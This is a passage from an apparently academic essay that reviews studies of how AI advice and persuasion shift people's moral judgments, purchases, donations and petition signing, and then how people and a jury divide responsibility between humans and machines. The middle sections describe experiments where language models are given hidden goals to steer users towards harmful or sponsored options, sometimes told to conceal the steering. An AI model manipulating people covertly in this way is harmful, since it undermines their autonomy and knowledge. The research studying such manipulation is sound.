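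Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also interpret the data differently from Mertens and colleagues. The research-methods blog Data Colada objects to averaging such different nudges. A hospital can learn very little about its prescribing screen from an average that combines pension defaults with posters about vegetables. The tick probably changes some orders, but the hospital would have to measure how many.

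### Advice from a system with no side to take

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,851 Americans read moral advice from ChatGPT and then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In one version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge. To get the advice, the researchers asked ChatGPT several times in December 2022 whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers were for the sacrifice and others were against it. The researchers kept three of each kind and showed each participant one. They told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral advisor.

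Krügel and colleagues analysed responses from the 767 people who could afterwards correctly identify their adviser and the advice. In both dilemmas, those who had read an argument for the sacrifice approved of it more often than those who had read an argument against it. In the bridge dilemma, the advice reversed the majority's judgment. When ChatGPT was named as the source, the differences were well above the usual threshold for statistical significance (z = 5.37 for the bridge and 3.76 for the switch, against a threshold of about 2). Naming ChatGPT made almost no difference to the effect.

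The exclusions may have inflated the result, since the people who remember advice are probably the ones who absorbed it. Because every participant received advice for one side or the other, the experiment can't show which of the two arguments influenced people. It does show that a system can sway people without being told to. ChatGPT had no instruction to persuade anyone, and its position changed from one conversation to the next.

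Later experiments mostly had similar results. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found in two studies with 1,925 people that ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's. The advice had no effect when it recommended taking a small reward immediately, and decisions based on negative emotions were also hard to change. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 people in 12 countries trusted human advisors more than AI but still tended to move their judgments towards the AI's advice.

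In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday conflicts between self-interest and the interests of others instead of trolley problems. In their first study, a language model wrote all the advice, but some participants believed it came from a human philosopher. Participants rated the supposedly human advisors as more trustworthy, but both kinds of advisor persuaded them equally. In the second study, participants used a live model that had just given them either sensible or irrelevant advice on other matters. The quality of that earlier advice made no difference to how much the model influenced them. In the third, a recommendation with good reasons was no more persuasive than one with no reasons, although absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each answer separately and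 defer to the system when the answer seems good enough.

In the trolley experiment and in Landes and colleagues' studies, people judged situations they were not in, and they might act differently if they were. For example, someone who agrees that one should pick up other people's litter may still walk past it.

### Systems with a hidden goal

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to consider imaginary purchases or personal conflicts. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three AI assistants. The first only tried to help, the second had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and the third had the same kind of goal plus a set of psychological tactics.

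In the personal conflicts, people moved to a harmful option in 42.3 per cent of cases with the hidden-goal assistant and 12.8 per cent with the helpful one. For purchases, the rates were 61.4 and 28.3 per cent in the paper's results section but 62.3 and 35.8 per cent in its abstract, a difference between the assistants of either 33.1 or 26.5 points. Adding the tactics barely changed these rates.

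A much larger project at Google DeepMind gave a similar result. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies on public policy, investments and food supplements, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. A third of the participants talked to a model instructed to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another third talked to a model that had a covert goal but was instructed not to deceive. The rest read cards that argued for one side.

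In the conversations about policy, 30.3 per cent of the first model's replies contained a manipulative technique, compared with 8.8 per cent of the second's. Yet the two models changed people's beliefs about policy equally well, and both did better than the cards. The explicit instruction helped on some measures in the other two areas. (On supplements, the model with only a covert goal was worse than the cards at strengthening a view that people already held.)

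Both models chose their own methods, but they had been given an outcome to promote, as had Sabour and colleagues' manipulative assistants. The results therefore don't show that AI manipulates people without any instruction. ChatGPT in the trolley experiment, by contrast, had no goal for its readers. When a system has an assigned goal, whoever assigned it is an obvious candidate for blame.

Akbulut and colleagues also gave participants a chance to act after the conversation. On policy, the models made people more willing to sign a petition than the cards did, but not significantly more willing to donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. On investments, the models made people more likely to stake money. On supplements, they changed beliefs but not behaviour. The charities, funds and supplements were all fictitious, though participants didn't know that at the time.

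### Petitions, donations and books

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with skilled human persuaders, across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Champion debaters, who had helped choose the policy topics and spent about eight hours preparing, moved opinion 8.3 points further than the control conversation did. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

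The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces. It wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

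These effects mostly faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of 10 months. When people in the donation experiment received another £1, about four and a half months after the first, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave. But the first donation had already gone to the charity. A temporary effect can still lead to a harmful act, for example if a doctor places a harmful order and only changes her mind the next morning.

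Changing opinions and changing acts also seem to require different methods. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models encouraged 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Compared with a neutral conversation, this raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first study and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second.

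With so few versions to compare, a moderate correlation could easily go undetected. The results for particular strategies and groups of people are better evidence. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures. The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The conversation could affect what they did with hardly any change in their opinions, so measuring only opinions would have missed much of the AI's influence.

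In the experiment closest to a nudge, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2026) secretly marked a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then let 2,012 regular readers choose a book to keep. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent chose a sponsored book. With a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8 per cent did, more than the 20 per cent expected by chance but not significantly more than with the search page. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people, 61.2 per cent chose a sponsored book.

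So the conversation influenced choices much more than the arrangement of the options, which had little effect. A pre-ticked order probably has more influence than a place at the front of a list, because it takes effect unless the doctor changes it. Still, this result is a reason not to treat the large effects of persuasive chatbots as evidence about an order that is pre-ticked without comment. The result also doesn't show that anyone was harmed, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and so were no worse than the others.

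### Whether people noticed

A person who doesn't notice an influence has no particular reason to resist it. Salvi and colleagues asked their participants afterwards whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, towards which books. They scored anyone who noticed nothing as zero. Average accuracy was 17.9 per cent with the persuasive chatbot, and 9.5 per cent when the chatbot was also instructed to hide its steering. However, fewer people chose a sponsored book when the steering was hidden (40.7 per cent).

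Only 22.3 per cent of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it favoured.

In Sabour and colleagues' study, more than three quarters of the people who talked to a manipulative assistant called it helpful. Participants were not asked directly about hidden motives, but in the purchase scenarios 13.2 per cent mentioned signs of influence unprompted when the assistant had only a goal, and 28.9 per cent did when it also had tactics. The tactics may therefore have made the manipulation more noticeable to a greater extent than they made it more effective.

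People can also misjudge how advice affects them, even when they know they have received it. In the trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues, 80 per cent said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But the judgments participants thought they would have made on their own still differed according to which advice they had read.

When Salvi and colleagues told people in advance that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled those books as sponsored, 55.5 per cent still chose one. The drop from 61.2 per cent was not statistically significant. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review, similarly reports that telling people about a nudge doesn't make them less susceptible to it, but that it matters whether they already wanted the option it favours.

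None of this shows that people were unable to resist. Even without a warning, almost four in ten of Salvi and colleagues' participants chose an unsponsored book, and Landes and colleagues' participants seem to have been less willing to follow advice when the reasons given for it were absurd. A "sponsored" label means that somebody has paid, but the book may still be good. A doctor who reads that nobody has checked the patient's kidneys learns what might be wrong with the option itself, so that kind of warning could work much better.

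False information is harder to resist, because people often can't recognise it. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims made in their study's conversations about policy. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. This kind of influence damages people's knowledge, and they can't correct for errors they can't detect.

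### From an average to one decision

Suppose a reader in Salvi and colleagues' study talked to the persuasive chatbot and chose a sponsored book. Persuasion changed at least (61.2 − 22.4)/61.2, or about 63 per cent, of such choices, by the same calculation as for the ticked drug, with the search page as the comparison. If we know nothing else about her, she would more likely than not have chosen an unsponsored book otherwise. But we can't be sure that she wouldn't have chosen a sponsored book anyway, because nobody can watch her make the same choice again without the chatbot.

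Average amounts give even less information about individuals. An extra 21 pence per person could mean that everybody gave a little more or that a fifth of the participants gave the whole pound. In fact, the AI persuaded more people to give something than the canvassers did, and those who gave also gave more. Similarly, an average shift of 13 points on an opinion scale could occur without anyone changing sides. Hackenburg and colleagues counted changes of side separately and found that 48 per cent of those who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

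It is also unclear how well these figures apply to doctors. In the experiments with real money or real signatures, participants were paid, spent several minutes in conversation and had little to lose. A doctor has training and a patient in front of her, which should make her harder to sway, but she may also be tired and have only ten seconds to spend on the order.

What the person was inclined to do beforehand would be better evidence about a single decision. If the log recorded that the doctor had selected a safe drug and changed it after the system displayed its suggestion, that would be good reason to think the suggestion made the difference. It wouldn't be conclusive, because some of Sabour and colleagues' participants also moved to a harmful option after talking to the assistant meant only to help.

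## How people and courts divide responsibility between humans and machines

People who judge an accident can rarely tell whether a machine's advice changed what somebody did, but they still assign responsibility, sometimes to the machine. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) mentions interviews from 1995 in which 21 per cent of computer science students held a computer morally responsible for wrongdoing.

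More recent studies often use vignettes, short invented stories in which researchers change one detail at a time to see how it affects people's ratings. Some of the machines in these stories can only warn or advise, while others can drive a car themselves.

### Systems that only warn

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people about a driver who reaches a junction in poor visibility while another car, which has priority, comes from the right. The driver has an AI assistant that can warn the driver by speaking or by vibrating the steering wheel, but does not drive. The assistant is on in some versions of the story and off in others. For 388 participants the story ended in a crash, and for the other 358 the driver avoided one. Each participant read one version and rated their agreement that the driver was responsible, and that the assistant was,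 from −100 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree).

| Average difference in points | Crash | Crash avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's rating minus the assistant's, with the assistant off | 143 | 165 |
| Change in the driver's rating with the assistant on | −28 | −43 |
| Change in the assistant's rating with the assistant on | +47 | +137 |
| Driver's rating minus the assistant's, with the assistant on | 68 | −14 (not significant) |

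When the assistant was on, participants held it more responsible and the driver less. They rated each party on a separate scale, so the two ratings did not have to move in opposite directions.

Longin and colleagues say that the driver and the assistant share responsibility, which describes the avoided crash better than the crash. Ratings ran from −100 to 100. With the assistant off, its average rating for the crash was 143 points below the driver's, so it was at most −43. Switching the assistant on added 47 points, which brings its average to 4 at most. On average, then, participants were either close to neutral or disagreed that the working assistant was responsible for the crash. For the avoided crash, its average was at least 37 (−100 plus 137), so participants clearly agreed that it was responsible.

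Longin and colleagues find it surprising that the assistant received more credit than blame. They compare this with a bias towards giving human advisers more credit for good results than blame for bad ones. But the difference may be reasonable. The assistant seems to have given its warning in both stories, and a good warning helps prevent a crash if the driver heeds it but doesn't help cause one if the driver fails to act on it. Strasser makes a similar point about drivers who ignore good directions. It is more puzzling that participants held the driver less responsible for the crash when there had been a warning, since the driver then had more information. Perhaps some suspected that the warning came too late or distracted the driver.

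In a follow-up study, Longin and colleagues gave 194 other people the crash story with a mechanical warning system instead of an AI assistant. Switching this system on didn't raise its rating; if anything, the rating fell by 14 points. So people seem to treat an AI system differently from a mechanical one that does the same job, yet participants in both studies strongly agreed that the system was a tool. It made no difference whether the AI assistant spoke or shook the wheel, so a human-sounding voice can't explain the difference between the two systems.

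The evidence that only AI reduces the driver's responsibility is weaker. With the mechanical system on, the driver's rating fell by 17 points. This drop was not significant in Longin and colleagues' statistical model. However, their 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 6 to 29 points. It excludes zero and overlaps with the AI assistant's interval of 17 to 38. People may see any working warning system as a partial excuse for the driver.

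Participants could rate only the driver and the assistant, so anyone who thought the assistant's maker had done a poor job could express this only through the assistant's rating.

### Advice about bail

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, tried to separate several things people may mean by "responsible". They used real cases from Broward County, Florida, where the COMPAS program had estimated how likely defendants were to reoffend. In their first study, 200 people each read eight cases in which a judge followed advice to grant or refuse bail. The advice came from a human adviser in four cases and from an AI program in the other four. Participants rated the adviser from −3 to 3 on eight kinds of responsibility, such as having the authority to prevent further offences, deserving blame for a new offence and owing compensation to the people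 it harmed.

Human advisers scored higher than the program on authority (by 0.75 points), on having the necessary skills (0.65) and on whether the task was theirs (0.33). The two didn't differ significantly on blame (a difference of 0.11 points), on causing the result or on owing compensation. In a second study, 194 people judged cases in which a human judge or the program made the decision alone, and again the two received about the same blame.

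Participants blamed the human adviser and the program about equally, but blame and compensation were the two kinds of responsibility they were least willing to assign to anyone. The content of the advice mattered far more than who gave it. Advice to refuse bail attracted 0.88 points less blame than advice to grant it, about eight times the difference between the human adviser and the program.

Participants blamed the program about as much as the human adviser, which is odd because they thought it had less of the skill needed to prevent a harm. Lima and colleagues explain this with a psychological theory in which people first ask whether an agent caused the harm. Both advisers had the same causal connection to the result, so neither could be excused for lacking one. But in the same theory, people who think the harm was unintentional then ask whether the agent should and could have prevented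 it. Participants rated the program lower on both points, so the theory seems to predict that they would blame it less.

Participants agreed most strongly that the adviser should justify the advice, and they expected this of the program almost as much as of the human. This sounds like answerability in Smith's sense, but participants may only have wanted to know which facts about the defendant raised the score.

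Lima and colleagues compared a program with a person who did the same job, and found that human decision-makers received 0.46 points more praise than the program. Longin and colleagues found that AI gets more credit than blame, but they compared a good and a bad result for the same assistant. Both findings can be true, because a program could get more credit than blame and still get less credit than a person would.

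Lima and colleagues didn't ask about the judge who took the advice, so their first study can't show whether people blame a judge less for following a program, or whether they think the judge and the program share responsibility at all. The judge also followed the advice in every case, so it is unclear what people would think of an adviser whose advice the judge rejected.

### When the person and the machine can both act

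A machine that acts on its own is a more obvious candidate for blame than one that only gives advice. Lima and colleagues describe an experiment by Caleb Furlough and colleagues in which people blamed robots about as much as humans if the robot was autonomous and the main cause of the harm. *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration* cites a 2020 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues, which found that when a driver and an automated car share control and both make mistakes, people blame the driver more.

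To find out what such judgments depend on, Tsirtsis and colleagues showed 50 people 16 simulated commutes in which a woman called Jane and an AI system take turns driving her to work. Jane knows which roads are closed, the AI knows where the traffic is jammed, and neither knows about accidents until the car gets close to them. At some point the AI asks Jane who should drive the rest of the way, and she decides. Jane fails to arrive on time in every commute, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how responsible she and the AI were for this.

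The 16 commutes formed eight pairs. Within each pair, the car took the same route and Jane made the same decision, but traffic differed on a road the car didn't take. In one version that road was clear, so Jane would have arrived on time if she had made the opposite decision about who should drive. In the other it was jammed, so she would have been late anyway.

On average, participants held Jane only 6.5 points more responsible when a different decision would have got her to work on time. The interval of plausible values runs from −0.8 to 13.8, so there may have been no effect. The difference should have been much larger if people thought that responsibility required the ability to change the outcome. Participants also varied a lot. Many held Jane more responsible when she could have arrived on time, but some gave her the same rating or a slightly lower one.

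Jane's average rating was higher when her decision was bad given what she knew at the time, as one would expect if people were applying the knowledge condition. Jane makes a mistake if she hands the car to the AI knowing that a closed road lies ahead of it, but she is unlucky if an accident she couldn't have known about blocks the way.

The AI's average rating was the same whether Jane had decided well or badly. The best predictor of this rating was how long the AI had been in control. Across the 16 commutes, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.96 for this measure, compared with 0.64 for a model based partly on whether Jane would have arrived on time without the AI's help. People therefore seem to have judged the AI by how much it did rather than by what difference it made, although its ratings didn't vary much between commutes.

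This also happened with the human driver, Jane. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested which of six models best predicted each participant's ratings of her. For 21 of the 50 participants, the best model counted only how long she had driven. These people may have taken "responsible" to mean little more than "involved". This reading was natural, because arriving late for work isn't much of a moral wrong and participants had no particular reason to think about blame.

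Participants held Jane more responsible than the AI overall, but she always decided who would drive. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of being human from the effect of being in charge. A version in which the AI made this decision and Jane had to accept it would help.

### How responsible people feel

People who act alongside a machine also form a view of their own responsibility, and this may affect how carefully they act. Kirchkamp and Strobel studied these feelings of responsibility in an experiment with 399 people in Jena, Germany, using real money. Each decider could choose a fair or an unfair way of paying the group. The fair option paid everyone €10, while the unfair one paid a decider €12 and a person who had no say only €2.

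Some participants decided alone, some with another person, and some with a computer. In the pairs, the unfair payment went ahead only if both parties chose it, so either one could guarantee a fair result. The computer chose the unfair option as often as people in an earlier session had, and participants knew this.

Deciders rated their responsibility for the outcome from 0 to 100 before they learned what it was. Those who decided alone felt 14 points more responsible than those with a human partner. Those with a computer partner felt 2 points less responsible than those with a human partner, a difference well within what chance could produce. That puts them about 16 points below people who decided alone, so a computer partner appears to have relieved people of responsibility about as much as a human one did. Kirchkamp and Strobel had expected people to feel more responsible with a computer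 than with a human partner, because a computer can't really take on part of the blame.

Having a partner, whether human or machine, probably should not have relieved participants of responsibility. Each decider could have prevented the bad result alone, like each of Jiang and Naumov's two factories. A lone decider who chooses the unfair option makes the unfair result certain, while one with a partner only makes it possible. Participants gave their ratings before they knew what the partner had done, so part of the drop may reflect this uncertainty. But once both have chosen the unfair option, neither has any excuse that a lone decider would not have.

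The computer partner stood in for a real participant, who received money but had no influence on the decision. Deciders did feel more responsible for this person's payment, by 19 points, than for that of a partner who could decide for himself. This seems reasonable, and it shows that people paid attention to who had a say.

The type of partner had no significant effect on guilt or on how often people chose the unfair option. Kirchkamp and Strobel had only about 60 deciders in each group, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Their computer was also unusually easy to understand, since it copied the choices of earlier participants. People might feel differently about a partner whose behaviour they couldn't predict.

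A person who oversees a machine may formally have a choice but few options. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to monitor an autonomous delivery drone in a simulation. Each person watched ten short videos in which the drone got into difficulty, for instance because of bad weather. The screen then showed six possible actions, and the person had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A support system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group.

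In the last video every action led to a crash. Afterwards, people left with one action felt less responsible for the crash than people with two, four or six. They also felt less strongly that they had caused it. How responsible people felt did not differ significantly between two, four and six actions, so it seems to depend on whether they had any choice at all.

The experiment shows that a sense of responsibility can be a poor guide to whether a person could have changed the outcome, though Faas and colleagues don't discuss this. Every action in the last video led to a crash, so people with six actions were no more able to save the drone than people with one. Those with six felt more responsible because they seemed to have a choice. They were like the lazy swimmer who doesn't know about the sharks, except that most of them were presumably trying to help.

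People who were offered only one action could still refuse it, but they rarely did. Faas and colleagues think this is because refusing would not have solved the drone's problem, and they call such an option a pseudo-choice. Limiting people to a single action was the only restriction that improved their decisions in the first nine videos, and the only one that made them feel less responsible. A company that wants both safety and a person who feels responsible may therefore not be able to get both from the same interface.

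It is unclear whether overseers who felt less responsible held the machine more responsible. Faas and colleagues state in their abstract that ratings of the AI and its developer didn't change with the number of actions. In their results section, they report the same for the developer, but a significant difference in ratings of the AI between people with one action and people with six. In any case, people can feel less responsible without thinking that anyone else is more responsible.

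### A jury's percentages

Unlike participants in an experiment, a civil jury may have to turn its judgment of responsibility into percentages and money. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he went through an intersection at about 62 miles (100 kilometres) an hour while bending down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

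In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla, Marquette University Law School (2025) reports. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by a defence-side law firm, describes the verdict as the first in America to hold Tesla liable for a death in a case tied directly to the operation of Autopilot. According to CBT News, Tesla owes $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. A further $200 million in punitive damages brings the total to about $243 million.

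Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault and that the car had no defect. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) has filed a brief supporting Tesla. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports Tesla's argument that the driver's recklessness caused the collision. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' reply that the jury had enough evidence to conclude that defects in the car contributed and that McGee had a false idea of how safe Autopilot was. The appeal was still pending in autumn 2026, so the verdict may not stand.

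The jury assigned the 33 per cent to the company that made the car. It could not have assigned a share to the car, which is not a legal person, even if every juror had thought the car deserved one. The verdict is therefore not evidence for or against the view that a machine can share responsibility. It fits well with Köhler's account, in which the people who make and use a machine are responsible if they neglect their duties.

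If the plaintiffs are right about what McGee believed, his belief makes Tesla more to blame and him less so. A company that gives its customers too much confidence in a system is partly to blame for what they do with it, and a customer with a false belief about the system is less to blame for relying on it. But this can only partly excuse McGee, since drivers know they shouldn't search the floor for a phone while approaching an intersection at that speed. He couldn't brake for people he hadn't seen, but he hadn't seen them because he chose to look for his phone.

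The jury's percentages divide the cost of the harm rather than the blame for it, and they add up to 100, which shares of moral responsibility need not do. Suppose the jurors had also found that someone carelessly removed a warning sign, and had assigned that person 10 per cent. McGee's percentage, Tesla's or both would have had to fall, even though McGee would have been just as inattentive and Tesla would have acted the same way.

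The jury assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla, but we can't conclude from these figures that the jurors thought McGee twice as blameworthy as Tesla. More than four fifths of what Tesla has to pay is punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter rather than compensate for a loss.

### From holding responsible to being responsible

Studies of this kind are good evidence of how people hold one another responsible. A company that plans to give its overseers only a single button now has some reason to expect them to feel less responsible when things go wrong. Other people may judge a driver who crashes despite an AI warning more leniently than she expected.

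The studies can also test what philosophers say about ordinary opinion. When there was a crash, Longin and colleagues' participants largely shared Hakli and Mäkelä's intuition that machines are not responsible in the way people are, but when the driver avoided a crash, they gave the assistant a lot of credit. Strasser wants to revise the convention that only people can be responsible, and people may already apply it less strictly to praise than to blame, perhaps because nobody loses anything by praising a machine.

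People can hold something responsible when it isn't. Courts in medieval France tried pigs for killing children and had some of them hanged. The trial records are excellent evidence about the courts but not about whether the pigs deserved punishment. To decide whether a pig or a warning system is responsible, we have to ask what it can understand.

One might object that philosophers also rely on judgments about cases. The argument that the lazy swimmer is not responsible for the child's death, for example, depends on people's intuitions about the case with the sharks. If the judgments of a few dozen philosophers count as evidence, it seems unfair to ignore those of 746 members of the public.

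Study participants' judgments should count for something, but only if they address the question at issue. A participant in Longin and colleagues' study who used the slider to rate the assistant may have meant that it helped cause the crash, that its makers should have done better, or that it deserved resentment. Only the last bears directly on whether a machine can share moral responsibility. Philosophers who discuss the swimmer at least say which kind of responsibility they mean, and others can ask them to defend their verdict.

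Faas and colleagues' study partly addresses this problem, because participants could rate the drone's developer separately. They held the AI and the developer about equally responsible, so people don't seem to mention the machine only as shorthand for the company. Faas and colleagues infer that participants treated the AI as a moral agent, which conflicts with most philosophical theories. But participants rated the statement "The system was responsible for the crash of the drone", and one can agree with a very similar statement about a faulty propeller. It would be better to ask participants whether the system owes anyone an apology or deserves resentment, and whether they still think so after considering what it can understand.

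A more radical reply is that humans invented responsibility, and there is nothing more to it than the practice of holding others responsible. Lima and colleagues suggest something like this when they treat morality as a social construct with particular goals. They think that if the public blames AI systems, holding these systems responsible alongside their users and designers may be inevitable. They acknowledge, however, that AI systems may not be suitable targets for blame.

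Even as an invented practice, blame can serve its purpose well or badly. If people blame others to obtain compensation, blaming a program doesn't help, because it owns nothing. If they want the guilty party to understand what it did, the target of blame has to be capable of understanding. If they want to discourage carelessness, blaming the program may do harm. Lima and colleagues mention that Facebook once said its algorithm had autonomously created anti-Semitic categories in its advertising system. Critics call this "agency laundering" because it distances a company from something its own people started.

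Lima and colleagues believe that this danger disappears if people who blame the machine also blame the humans involved. They are right in principle, since blaming a program need not reduce anyone else's blame, but it may do so in practice. Longin and colleagues' participants could have held the assistant more responsible without holding the driver less responsible, but they lowered the driver's rating by 28 points. The results for the mechanical system suggest that part of this drop had nothing to do with AI. Whatever its cause, the drop would be justified only if the warning had left the driver less able to see or avoid the danger.
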